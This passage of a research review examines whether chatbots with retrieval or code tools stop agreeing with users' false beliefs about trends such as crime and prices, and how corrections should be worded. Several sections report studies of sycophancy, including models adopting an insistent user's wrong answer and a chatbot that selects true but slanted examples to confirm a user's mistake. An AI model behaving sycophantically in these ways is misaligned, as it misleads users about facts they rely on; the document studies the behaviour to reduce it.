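| Interleaved | Figures from the database that were correct | 58–59% |
| Interleaved | The model's own figures that were correct | 5–17% |
| Augmented | Numbers that matched the retrieved tables | 99% |
| Augmented | Conclusions from those numbers that were correct | 72–76% |

The ranges cover a smaller and a larger version of each trained model. The interleaved design was far more accurate than the model's memory, but about four in ten of the retrieved figures were still wrong. Usually, this was because Data Commons returned a figure for something related to the question, often because it had no data on the exact subject. This is like answering a question about burglaries with the rate for all property crime.

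The 99% for the augmented design measures how faithfully Gemini copied numbers from the tables, not whether they were the right tables. The accuracy of the conclusions matters more for a remembered trend, because "higher than in 1985" is a conclusion drawn from two numbers. About a quarter of the conclusions were wrong or went beyond the data.

Both designs also often returned no data. Data Commons answered only about a quarter of the questions the interleaved models wrote, and the augmented design used Data Commons statistics in 24 to 29 of the 101 replies. Data Commons had more than 180,000 variables for the United States but far fewer for most other countries, so a claim about crime in Portugal would have been harder to check than one about crime in the United States.

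*Knowing When to Ask* includes an example that tests a trend. When asked whether the use of renewable energy had increased in the world, the interleaved version replied that renewables' share of energy consumption was 18.71%, up from 16.87% in 2000. Those figures came from Data Commons. The reply described the 18.71% as current, although it was from 2021. It also wrongly stated that wind was the largest source of renewable energy, when hydropower supplies more. That claim wasn't checked against the database because the model hadn't attached a figure to it.

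### Statistics tools since DataGemma

Later tools let general-purpose models query official databases without special training. *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (Shah, September 2025) announced a connection that uses a common standard for linking models to outside programs. A model can use it to find out which data exist, fetch them and write a report. The ONE Campaign, which promotes investment in Africa, used it to build a tool for exploring health funding. Developers had to run the connection on their own computers until February 2026, when the free hosted service that Moscoe describes became available. Neither announcement gives a measure of accuracy, so it isn't clear how much the newer arrangement improves on DataGemma's results.

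The International Monetary Fund has built a similar tool called StatGPT. In *StatGPT*, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) explain that the model only translates a request into a query for an official database. The database then returns the published figure, so the model can't make one up.

Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the Dangers of Asking AI About Statistics* (2026) reports a test in which ChatGPT was asked for a table of economic growth in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. Its accuracy was 34% over ten requests in one conversation and 17% over ten requests in separate conversations. Accuracy fell to 14% over five requests made with the report itself loaded into the conversation. These percentages presumably count individual figures, since ten tables each marked right or wrong couldn't produce 34%.

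Five attempts are too few to show that loading the report made things worse, but having the right document clearly wasn't enough. A chatbot that finds the correct official publication online and reads a growth or crime rate from it could fail in the same way.

The errors are hard to notice because they are plausible. The IMF's *Why the Official Statistics Community Needs StatGPT* (2025) describes a model that returned 117.1 when asked for a debt ratio. The published figures were 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt. A database query would have returned one of the published figures exactly, but the model would still have had to work out whether the user meant gross or net.

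### Reading tables and running code

Many chatbots can now write a short program, run it and use the result. This removes one source of error, since a model reading a long column of numbers can lose its place. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLATISA*, asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to locate the highest and lowest values in series of numbers given as plain text, which a one-line program would do correctly every time. GPT-4o found both in 47.4% of cases. Numbering the values and adding a chart raised that to 54.2%, and the researchers' own model, trained for such tasks, reached 86.8%.

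Code also avoids the limit on how much a model can read. A program can pick out two rows from a file of 80,000 records without the model reading the rest, and it can try every start year as easily as one. The bottom row of the petrol table required 135 comparisons, which a program can do far more easily than a model working through the text.

A chatbot that writes code to check a claim can still choose the wrong dataset or filters. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 tasks that required writing programs to fetch and process data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. The tasks included finding unemployment gaps between women and men, rankings of countries and changes in prices. An answer counted as correct only if the dataset, the filters (such as age group or country), the form of the result, the values and the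 unit were all right. Sonnet 5 attempted each task three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

| What the model received | Programs that ran | Correct answers | Share of the programs that ran but gave a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 79% | 28% | 65% |
| The task and a description of the dataset | 77% | 51% | 33% |
| The same, with up to three attempts and error messages | 100% | 77% | 23% |
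| The same, with up to three attempts and no error messages | 97% | 77% | 21% |

The description listed the dataset's categories and units but not the answer. It reduced the number of runs with the wrong filters from 39 to 4. Without it, the model often had to guess Eurostat's codes, and a wrong guess can still return a believable number. The difference was clearest in four tasks that depended on understanding a statistical concept. Sonnet 5 got none of the 12 runs right with the task alone and five right with the description.

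Allowing Sonnet 5 more attempts raised its score by the same amount whether or not it saw its error messages. It received another attempt only if its program failed to run or produced output in an invalid form, so it did not retry programs that returned a believable but wrong number. Even with three attempts, about one in five of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer.

Some of these errors would be harmless in a conversation. In an earlier run, Sonnet 5 scored 53% instead of 77% with three attempts and error messages. The instructions hadn't specified how to label rankings and units, and most of the drop came from the scoring software rejecting correct figures in an unexpected format. Other errors would mislead a user, such as confusing percentage points with percent. A rise in unemployment from 4% to 5% is an increase of one percentage point, or 25%, and a chatbot that mixed up the two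 would badly misstate the change.

The tasks were also easier than checking a remembered trend in one important way, because each named the dataset to use. A user who says that petrol used to be cheaper is unlikely to specify the price for all grades in American cities. But Necula had switched off the model's reasoning, which might have caught some of the mistakes.

A program will also compute a meaningless comparison without raising an error, such as one between the old and new versions of the American victimization survey. The warning against that comparison is in the documentation, which the program does not process unless instructed to.

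Necula recommends an independent check of the dataset, codes, units and calculation against a specification written in advance. An ordinary chatbot has no such specification, because the user has only made a passing remark. Its program can still print the name of the series, the place, the unit, and the first and last values with their dates. If the printout reads "all grades, US cities, $1.115 in 1998, $3.396 in 2025, not adjusted for inflation", the user can see that the comparison starts from 1998 and does not account for the rise in wages.

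## Whether retrieved evidence reduces agreement with the user

A chatbot given the right figures usually agrees less with a mistaken user. The size of the reduction depends heavily on the model, and a search that turns up the wrong material can make the answer worse. No experiment seems to have tested the same chatbot on the same false beliefs about trends with and without retrieval. The closest ones use other kinds of false belief, and several give the model the evidence instead of making it search.

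### The same mistake with and without evidence

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave four openly available models obscure factual questions and kept the ones each model got wrong from memory. In one version of the test, a user then insisted on that wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. The model received either no documents or one of three sets of extracts. The table shows how often the model gave the user's wrong answer.

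| Model | No documents | Documents on the topic only | Relevant documents without the answer | Documents with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 72.1% | 23.9% | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 69.1% | 18.2% | 12.9% | 1.1% |
| gpt-oss | 34.3% | 22.0% | 23.2% | 4.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 94.5% | 92.5% | 84.8% | 49.1% |

Documents with the answer nearly eliminated agreement in three of the models, but Nemotron still gave the user's answer about half the time.

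Part of the fall is unrelated to the user, because the documents also corrected the models' own mistakes. The models had already given these wrong answers without a user suggesting them, so they might well have repeated them to anyone. To isolate the user's influence, Pagadala and colleagues kept the documents containing the answer and compared accuracy with and without the insistent user. The user's insistence cut Nemotron's accuracy from 73.2% to 40.3% and gpt-oss's from 94.9% to 82.4%. Qwen3.5 lost 3.5 percentage points and Gemma 4 lost 2.4.

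gpt-oss more often refused to answer than gave in. Of the 468 questions it had answered correctly without the user, it declined to answer 34 and switched to the user's answer on 19. Doubao did something similar in Liu and colleagues' test, where an instruction not to flatter made it vaguer.

Documents that covered the topic but didn't contain the answer also cut agreement sharply in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. With those documents, both models gave no definite answer about 70% of the time. A chatbot that finds ten articles about crime but no figures might behave the same way. Its false agreement rate would fall even though it hadn't checked the user's memory against any data.

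### When the chatbot has to find the evidence

Pagadala and colleagues also let Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search about 100,000 documents themselves. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, each model gave that answer in about 20% of runs, compared with 2 or 3% without the suggestion. Answers that avoided the user's mistake were often still wrong, since even with no suggestion Qwen3.5 was right only 29% of the time and Nemotron 13%.

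In a smaller test, with about 25 questions per model, the researchers put a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results. The models opened a page that settled the question in only 36 to 46% of runs. When the researchers put the decisive passage directly in the prompt, accuracy was higher than with ordinary search by 57.1 points for Qwen3.5 and 26.0 points for Nemotron. Nemotron could have gained more, but in 19 of 51 runs it kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer, even though it had the passage from the start.

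An official crime table at the top of the results may therefore do little good if the chatbot reads only the preview.

Live web search can help a great deal when someone has already checked the claim. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. They scored the models with F1, averaged equally over the six ratings. On this measure, which runs from 0 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.50 higher in its version with web search. Two Gemini models did worse with search than without it, probably because they had trouble retrieving useful sources, and they hardly ever cited any.

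But 46% of GPT-4o's replies with search linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim, so the model often needed only to copy the verdict. Such articles exist for prominent claims about national crime, but not for a user's memory of burglaries on their street. The prompts also attributed each claim to its original source and didn't say that the user believed it. The gain is therefore evidence that search improves fact-checking, but only indirect evidence that it helps a model disagree with the user. The models date from early 2025 or earlier.

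### Evidence that comes with caveats

Official statistics usually come with warnings about gaps and changes in method, and a user who dislikes the figures can seize on those warnings. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle this, using 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment. The assessment's experts rate their confidence in each finding as very high, high, medium or low, and the models had to match the experts' rating.

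In one condition, the user said several researchers disagreed with the correct rating. The table shows how often four of the 19 models still chose that rating as Koneru and colleagues added more of the assessment's text.

| Text supplied | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 4.3% | 7.4% | 28.3% | 26.9% |
| Plus the evidence for it | 38.1% | 26.6% | 24.0% | 16.6% |
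| Plus gaps in the research | 35.8% | 29.2% | 19.4% | 11.7% |
| Plus the experts' reasons for their rating | 58.6% | 56.5% | 49.6% | 47.3% |

The evidence made Mistral and Qwen much harder to sway, but it made Llama and Gemma easier to sway, and the list of research gaps made those two even easier to sway. All four models did best when given the experts' explanation of their rating, which typically uses the standard confidence terms, so a model could often have copied the answer from it. Even then, they chose the wrong rating in 41 to 53% of cases, though they might have made some of those errors without any pressure from the user.

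These are small, old models that could reply only with a letter, and current chatbots probably do better. Still, the result suggests that if a user says "the police just stopped recording it", a chatbot that has read about gaps in the FBI's 2021 data might treat them as a reason to agree. The gaps don't explain a fall in crime that also appears in other years and other records. Explaining how much the gaps matter would probably help more than just listing them.

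### Why a source can outweigh the user

These results may arise because models treat a user's belief as one more piece of information and give it too much weight. Shapira and colleagues tested this idea on Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. They took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence supporting the wrong option that another model rated most plausible.

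The sentence attributed the wrong answer to the user, a friend, an expert, a textbook or several sources that agreed. In another condition, the model called a lookup tool that returned the wrong answer. Models followed the credible sources far more often than the user, and the user more often than the friend. A tool result was among the strongest influences. When the sentence gave the source's past accuracy as 20%, 50% or 90%, models followed the source more often as the stated accuracy rose.

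Shapira and colleagues also tested how models respond when the user and a source disagree. A message might say that a professor had chosen one wrong answer and that the user believed another. The researchers swapped the two answers between professor and user in case one was more tempting. When models abandoned their original answer, they adopted the source's more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin. This is encouraging for retrieval, because official figures should be able to outweigh a user's memory. However, both suggested answers in this test were always wrong.

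The user's belief shifted replies by a similar amount whether the prompt said that the user would see the reply or that only a private grader would see it and score it for accuracy. A model that knew the right answer and was merely being polite should have given that answer to the grader. The researchers checked that the models understood who would read the reply, and added a points game in which the best move depended on the reader to test whether the models could act on that information.

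The result doesn't rule out approval training as a cause, because training could have left models with a habit of accepting what users say, even when no user is watching. The result does suggest that giving the model better evidence is a sensible remedy, since the problem seems to be how the model weighs claims rather than a tendency to please the reader.

When users only said that a lookup tool had returned the wrong answer, most of the models changed their answers nearly as much as when it actually had. A user who writes "I checked the FBI figures and crime is up" might therefore sway a chatbot almost as much as the figures would. The chatbot can guard against this by looking up the figures itself, which would also show whether the user had read them correctly.

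### The cost of resisting the user

Models that follow users less often also tend to follow sources less often. In Shapira and colleagues' comparison, Opus 5 gave in to users far less often than Sonnet 5. But it also followed a credible source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, so it missed many useful corrections. Instructions against sycophancy made the four models follow both users and sources less often, and the two drops had a correlation of 0.87.

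Some invented numbers show what this means for retrieval. Suppose a chatbot's memory is right about 60% of trends, and it looks up every claim. If the figures conflict with its memory, it follows them with probability *a*. If the figures point to the right answer with probability *r*, and errors in the figures are unrelated to errors in memory, its accuracy is

*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × 0.6

| How often the chatbot follows the figures | Figures right 90% of the time | Figures right 40% of the time |
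|---|---|---|
| 98%, like Sonnet 5 with a credible source | 89% | 40% |
| 27%, like Opus 5 with a credible source | 68% | 55% |

Retrieval improves on the chatbot's memory only if *r* is above 60%, and the more readily the chatbot follows sources, the more retrieval helps or hurts. The retrieved figures may not be good, since even the best models in TSVer judged only about 64% of claims correctly after choosing their own data.

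Bad figures can also entrench the user's mistake. For example, a chatbot that mixed up the old and new versions of the American victimization survey could confirm a false memory of rising property crime and link to two official documents, giving the user more reason to believe it.

The 27% figure probably overstates how strongly Opus 5 would hold to its own answer after a real search. The sources in that test asserted an answer without showing data, and the model often had good reason to trust its own. When Xiao and Yu let Opus 5 search for facts it couldn't have known, the user's mistaken belief did not reduce its accuracy. Crime trends fall between these two cases, because the model knows most of the history but may be missing the years that matter.

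Resisting users and resisting sources also seem to depend on some of the same parameters, though far from all of them. Using only examples of sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues selected 1,000 of the billions of parameters in each of two small open models and set them to zero. The models then gave in to users less often, and their general abilities hardly changed, but they also accepted corrections from credible sources less often. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from such sources, about a third of the parameters were the same, compared with 70 to 85% when they repeated it using different examples of sycophancy.

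That leaves room for training a model to resist users without ignoring evidence, which Vennemeyer and colleagues' results also suggest is possible.

### Searching on a false assumption

Retrieval can do harm when the question contains a mistake. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without search, mostly using Wikipedia as the source. Some questions rested on a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay, and the right response was to point out the problem or decline to answer. Others were similar but answerable, such as how many cubs a tiger has.

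Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 50.8% to 65.3%. But on the false-premise questions, the share of appropriate responses fell from 69.6% to 60.7%, possibly because searching can turn up something that resembles an answer.

Much of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 83.4% to 33.7%. Without it, the average fell only about 4 points, from 67.8% to 64.1%. Two of the larger models, Kimi-K2 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, did slightly better with search. The danger seems real for weak models but fairly small for strong ones.

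Xie and colleagues found that models were better at declining to answer when the search results included evidence of the problem with the question. Such evidence should be easier to find for "Why has crime got so much worse?", which can also be a false-premise question, than for the question about tigers. Few web pages say that tigers don't lay eggs, but many report that crime has fallen, and a chatbot that words its query neutrally should have a fair chance of finding one.

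### Confidence after a search

A search can also make a model more confident in a wrong answer. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to state its confidence in its answers. They compared its confidence on questions it got wrong in all three setups below. They used two sets of questions, one from real web searches and one that required combining several facts.

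| Setup | Confidence when wrong, web questions | Confidence when wrong, multi-fact questions |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 88% | 86% |
| Search, with no extra training | 90% | 91% |
| Search, after training to use it | 95% | 97% |

Search made the model right more often. With training, its accuracy rose from 15.5% to 43.1% on the web questions and from 18.7% to 27.4% on the others. But when it was wrong, users could tell even less from its stated confidence than before.

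Running code had the opposite effect. On three sets of mathematics problems, the model's confidence in its wrong answers fell from about 97% without code to between 87% and 89% after it was trained to use code. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a program gives clear feedback when something fails, while search results are noisy and lack that check. A chatbot checking a trend may search for a table and then run code to calculate the change. A successful calculation could make it more confident in a table that covers the wrong crime or years.

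This result comes from a single small model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others. Xuan and colleagues also reduced the overconfidence by rewarding models in training for stating their confidence accurately, so searching doesn't have to make models overconfident.

### What forecasting adds

Search may be more useful for some subjects than others. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten models' forecasts with and without web search on 150 questions, 30 in each of five subjects, from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. Each model made forecasts at five points while each question was open and could see only web pages from before the date of the forecast.

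Lee and colleagues scored forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. A forecast of 80% for something that happens scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and lower is better. They then compared each model with the betting market:

skill = 1 − (model's average Brier score / market's average Brier score)

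A model that does as well as the market has a skill of 0, and one that does worse has a negative skill.

| Subject | Models that did better with search | Average change in skill |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 10 of 10 | +0.96 |
| Sport | 10 of 10 | +0.39 |
| Financial markets | 5 of 10 | +0.07 |
| Science and technology | 4 of 10 | −0.03 |
| Politics | 3 of 10 | −0.08 |

Search most clearly harmed GPT-5.2's political forecasts. Without search, their error was about the same as the market's, but with search it was 48% larger. More searching wasn't always better. Claude Opus 4.5's skill was highest when it ran four to seven searches, though it may have searched more on harder questions.

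The results for economics and sport fit the idea that retrieval helps most when it can supply recent, relevant numbers, so it should also help with claims about prices and sporting records. Crime is a political subject, but the result for politics is harder to apply to it because last year's murder rate is already on record, unlike the outcome of next month's vote. A search about crime could still return as much partisan commentary as a search about an election, and a model that relied on it could go wrong in the same way.

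Forecasting tests also don't involve a user with a mistaken memory, so they can show where search adds information but not whether it makes a chatbot less likely to agree with the user. The average loss in politics is small and comes from only 30 questions, and Lee and colleagues give no margins of error, so it could be due to chance.

### A politician's claim about crime

At least one search-connected chatbot has publicly contradicted a prominent claim about crime. In August 2025, Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, introduced Truth Search AI, a search tool built on Perplexity's technology. Trump had posted on the network that crime in Washington was "totally out of control". Newstalk ZB reported that the tool's answer to a question about this disputed the claim and cited "substantial declines in violent crime" through 2024 in FBI and Justice Department reports. The Jerusalem Post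 reported that The Daily Beast asked the tool a similar question and got a "No" that also referred to official data.

It isn't clear how much the retrieved pages contributed. In Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025), reporters asked the tool and Perplexity's public website seven other questions. Fox News was the most common or the only source in all seven Truth Social replies, while the public site drew on a wider range, yet most of the answers were similar. The outlets may have reported the same facts, or the model may have relied mainly on what it learned in training.

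The reply also answered a slightly different question. "Out of control" is mostly a judgment about how much crime there is, and crime can still be high after falling substantially. The decline would directly answer someone who said that violent crime in Washington had risen since 2023.

The journalists were also asking about someone else's claim. Truth Search AI contradicted the president on his own platform, but none of them told it that they personally remembered a safer Washington.

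## How a correction is worded and whether it changes the user's mind

A chatbot can find the right figures and still write a reply that doesn't change the user's mind. Suppose an American user writes, "I miss how safe our street felt in 2006. There's so much more burglary everywhere now." The first sentence describes a feeling and needs no checking, but the second is false for the country as a whole.

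### Three sample replies

One reply, invented like the others here, puts the figure where the user will hardly notice it:

> I'm so sorry. Feeling safe at home matters a lot, and many people miss the days when they didn't have to think about locks. Burglary does seems to be down by 74% by some measures, but statistics can't capture everything, and your feelings are valid. What do you miss most about those days?

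Another answers the claim first:

> Burglary has become much less common. The FBI's figures show 732 burglaries per 100,000 people in 2006 and 194 in 2025, a fall of nearly three quarters. Those are national figures for crimes the police recorded, so burglary may still have risen on your street. If you tell me the town, I can look for local figures.

Both replies are friendly and mention the fall. But the first gives no source or starting year and takes back the figure in the same sentence, so a user could easily think the chatbot had agreed with them. The second gives the user something to check and doesn't hedge by saying that crime statistics are complicated.

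The chatbot shouldn't use the remark about the user's street to console users by telling them that crime must have risen where they live. In *Explaining Misperceptions of Crime* (2018), Esberg and Mummolo found that people in counties with rising crime were not substantially more likely to be wrong about the national trend than people in counties where it was falling. Lopez and Graham did find some link with local property crime, so the chatbot can't rule out a local rise either. It is better for the chatbot to offer to look up the local trend than to guess.

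If the user is right, the reply can be just as short. To someone who says there used to be more birds in the garden, a chatbot could write:

> You're right that there were more birds around. Researchers estimated in 2019 that the United States and Canada had lost 29% of their wild birds, or nearly 3 billion, since 1970. I can't tell whether the same happened in your garden.

A chatbot that added a warning about rosy memories would be casting doubt on a memory that the record supports.

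### What one sentence of data can do

*The Stability of Criminal Justice Policy Views* (Esberg, Mummolo and Westwood, 2020) tested a correction much like the second reply. The correction, a single sentence, named the FBI and gave the American homicide rate as 5.5 per 100,000 people in 2000 and 4.9 in 2015. Other participants read a short report on a European football match instead. Everyone then had to say whether the rate was higher or lower in 2015 than in 2000, and "I don't know" counted as wrong.

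| Experiment | Correct without the figures | Correct with the figures |
|---|---|---|
| First, with workers from an online job site | 44% | 89% |
| Second, with a more representative sample | 18% | 73% |
| Third, with a more representative sample | 23% | 66% |

These are large effects for one sentence. Most people who got the question wrong without the figures seem to have believed their answers, since offering them 25 cents for a right answer reduced errors by only about five percentage points.

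However, the question asked for exactly what the sentence had said, so participants could answer correctly by remembering the sentence without believing it. There is some evidence that they did believe it. In the second experiment, the figures also raised people's confidence in their answers by 14 points on a 100-point scale. In the third, making people rate companies and brands before they answered didn't weaken the effect. But the rating task delayed their answers by only minutes, and none of the participants had just told someone that murder was rising. A chatbot user who has just said so may be more inclined to defend the claim.

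The third experiment is also relevant to chatbot replies that give the figure late. Some participants read the same statistics at the bottom of a news story about a double homicide. Esberg and Mummolo reported that the statistics then improved accuracy by 27 points instead of 42. The story without statistics had no significant effect. It isn't clear how much of the difference came from the position of the statistics and how much from the vivid crime described above them. A chatbot that dwells on the user's fears before giving the data would combine both.

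Doubts about the source did less to reduce the accuracy of people's beliefs. When a senator from the participant's own party disparaged the crime data, the gain in accuracy fell by about 10 points in the first experiment and from 55 to 48 in the second. But people also became less sure of their answers, and their confidence in the FBI's data dropped by about 10 points. If a user says the police manipulate the numbers, a chatbot could also check the national victimization survey, which doesn't depend on police records.

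### How long a correction lasts

Larsen and Olsen (2020), in *Reducing Bias in Citizens’ Perception of Crime Rates*, mailed people correct information about burglary rates and tracked beliefs in a survey panel of 4,895 people. The mailing substantially reduced misperceptions, and the effect was still detectable several weeks later, but the pessimism eventually returned. They conclude that people would be less pessimistic if they continually received correct figures.

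A chatbot could keep offering corrections, at least to a user who keeps raising the subject, but it's less clear that anyone would tolerate this.

The results from Bogotá are weaker. The city's homicide rate had halved in a decade, and robberies had fallen over two years. In *Mind the Gap*, Ardanaz, Corbacho and Ruiz-Vega (2014) had interviewers visit households there in late 2012 and offer each person two identical envelopes, one empty and one containing a flyer with those two facts. Of the people who got the flyer, 11% said they felt safer than in 2010, compared with 8% of those who got the empty envelope. The flyer made no significant difference to whether people felt safer than a decade earlier, even though homicides had fallen over that period.

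Before they opened the envelopes, 63% of people said robberies were rising, and the flyer had no detectable effect on how safe this group felt. It had the most effect on people who thought robberies had stayed the same, raising the share who felt safer by 7 points. If that pattern holds for chatbots, corrections will have the least effect on the users who most need them.

The interviewers also timed the reading, and about half of the people with a flyer spent less than a minute on it. Ardanaz and colleagues estimate that the effect on feeling safer was twice as large, at 6 points, for those who read for longer. But their calculation assumes that the flyer had no effect on the quick readers. Assigning the whole effect to the other half roughly doubles it, so the larger estimate isn't separate evidence that longer reading helps.

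Two or three weeks later, the researchers phoned people again. By then 18% of those who had received the flyer felt safer than in 2010, compared with 13% of the others, so that effect hadn't faded. However, only 13% believed that robberies had decreased, compared with 11% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Together with the American results, this suggests that people can easily take in a figure when they read it but retain little of it a few weeks later, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

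### Beliefs, worry and policy views

Correcting people's beliefs about crime doesn't seem to reduce their worry about it much. In the American experiments, people who had learned that homicide was falling didn't feel significantly safer. They also didn't change their minds about the death penalty, minimum sentences or most of the other policies Esberg and colleagues asked about. In the first experiment they were less likely to say they planned to buy a gun, but the next two experiments didn't replicate this result.

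Changing policy views took much more pressure. When participants saw the crime figures and a false claim that most people of their race, gender and party disagreed with them about minimum sentences, about 6% more of them changed their position than in the control group. Making people write an argument for the other side changed the position of about 14%. A chatbot should not do either to someone who has only mentioned burglary.

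Accurate figures can push opinion in an unexpected direction. In *Crime trend perceptions, negative emotions, and public punitiveness* (2022), Shi gave some of 441 Americans accurate information about crime trends. The information didn't reduce their anger or fear, and it increased their support for harsh punishment. *Heavy hand or a helping hand* (2022) describes a similar experiment within a 2017 survey in Panama. Messages that crime was rising and messages that it was falling both increased demand for punitive policies over social ones, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's summary, *Does the Framing of Information on Crime Rates Affect Citizens' Preferences* (2021). Perhaps any mention of crime makes people think about it and want tougher policies, or perhaps people who hear that crime is falling decide that tough policies work.

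Inflation figures, by contrast, do seem to change people's wider judgements. *The Effects of Inflation Information* (2026) reports two large survey experiments in which such figures could substantially alter how Americans rated the economy and the president. The effect depended heavily on whether the figures showed inflation rates or prices, which many people mix up. An earlier version of the study, *Inflation Conflation* (2026), also found that trends in the inflation rate strongly influenced people's economic and political judgements.

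If a user complains about a shopping bill and a chatbot replies only that inflation has fallen, the reply could change the user's opinion of the government without addressing the complaint. In one more sentence, the chatbot could give the rise in prices and explain that prices can keep rising while inflation falls.

### Talking to a model from before 1930

In one experiment, conversations with an AI changed people's beliefs about a long decline without showing them a trend. *Time Machine Experiments* recruited 240 people in the United States and Britain. About half talked to Talkie, a model trained only on English text published before 1930, and the rest talked to GPT-5.5.

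Participants rated how much people valued "being kind, honest, nice, and good" today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago, on a scale from 1 to 7. They did this before and after using their model. They first asked it some questions, then played a game in which they predicted whether it would call a situation good, bad or neither, and what reason it would give. One situation was a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could already support the household. Participants got up to three attempts at each of four situations, with feedback, and then talked to the model again. The median session took 22 minutes.

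The table shows how far participants rated people today below people in the past. The figures for 20 years follow from the average ratings.

| Perceived decline, in points | Pre-1930 model, before | Pre-1930 model, after | GPT-5.5, before | GPT-5.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 years | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Over 20 years | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The gap between participants' ratings of people today and people 100 years ago narrowed by 0.87 points with the old model, mostly because the average rating of people a century ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66. Ratings of people today barely changed. With GPT-5.5, the gap narrowed by 0.08 points. Before talking to the old model, 61% of participants said, when asked directly, that people valued morality less now than 100 years ago, and 41% said so afterwards. With GPT-5.5, the share fell from 54% to 50%.

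GPT-5.5 was a control. It played the same guessing game about its own moral opinions, and its task didn't include presenting surveys, crime rates or any other evidence about change over time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that vivid experience persuades people more than data does, or whether a modern chatbot with trend data would have persuaded them.

The researchers list other limits. The two models differed in size, style and ability as well as in the date of their training text, and participants knew when they were talking to the historical one, so the effect can't be attributed to any one of these differences. Talkie's developers have also released a model of the same design trained on modern text, which would be a better control. The second set of ratings came only minutes after a single session, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. The study also covered only one historical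 model, one language and one kind of belief.

Participants tended to ask the old model about women, race and homosexuality, topics on which they probably expected its views to shock them. The researchers accept that this may have caused some of the change in ratings of kindness and honesty. The old model's answers are also an unreliable guide to ordinary behaviour, because it learned from what literate people published and libraries kept.

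The 20-year row matters more for remembered trends, because most participants could remember that far back. More than half of the decline they perceived over that period remained after the conversation. None of the participants were adults in the 1920s, so the 100-year question tested an impression they had picked up elsewhere. There is also no record of everyday kindness in the 1920s to show whether the new ratings were more accurate than the old ones.

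### Examples chosen to please

A chatbot can mislead a user without saying anything false by picking examples that suit the user. Batista and Griffiths (2026) open *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* with the question of whether films are getting longer, and suggest that a user who asks whether they are getting shorter will probably get an equally encouraging answer. They then analyze how this affects a perfectly rational user who doesn't know that the examples are slanted.

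Suppose burglary would be up in 80% of towns if it were rising nationally, and in 20% if it were falling. A user thinks there is a 60% chance that it is rising, or odds of 1.5 to 1. By Bayes' rule, each town with a rise multiplies those odds by four (0.8 / 0.2), and each town with a fall divides them by four.

A user believes burglary is rising when it is actually falling. If the chatbot reports figures from five towns picked at random, typically one shows a rise and four show a fall, and the user's confidence that burglary is rising drops to about 2%. A sycophantic chatbot also reports correct figures from real towns, but it picks the towns as if the user were right. Typically four then show a rise and one shows a fall, and the user's confidence climbs to 99%.

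Batista and Griffiths also prove that such examples bring users as a group no nearer the truth. Write *d*₀ for what users knew at the start, *d*₁ for the chatbot's example and *h* for a hypothesis, such as "burglary is rising". If users state each hypothesis as often as the starting evidence warrants, then

average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

In the example, 60% of users would tell the chatbot that burglary is rising and 40% that it is falling. After the chatbot had shown them enough examples, nearly all of them would be sure of whatever they had said, and the average belief would still be 60%. This would happen whether or not burglary had really risen, because the chatbot chose what to show without checking the facts.

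In one experiment, 557 people tried a version of Wason's number puzzle in which the hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even. Everyone started with 2, 4, 6. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and estimated how likely they were to be right, and GPT-5.1 then showed them another set of three numbers that fitted the rule. The researchers varied how GPT-5.1 chose the sets.

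| How the AI chose the next numbers | Found the rule | Change in confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the model did about as badly as when it was instructed to confirm people's guesses. In a fifth group, where the model was instructed to be enthusiastic and validating, 11.8% of people found the rule.

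The comparison with random numbers is weaker than it looks because it wasn't among the main predictions, and 16.1% of the random-number group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses the AI confirmed. The difference in success between confirming and contradicting the guess could also be due to chance, though the difference in confidence is clear. Nobody cares much about a number puzzle, as Batista and Griffiths say, but people may hold on to a memory of their own street whatever examples they see.

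Still, the model is a good reason to show users the national rate for every year since 2006 instead of the rates for a handful of towns, because a full series leaves much less room to choose which figures to present.

### Whether to correct the user at all

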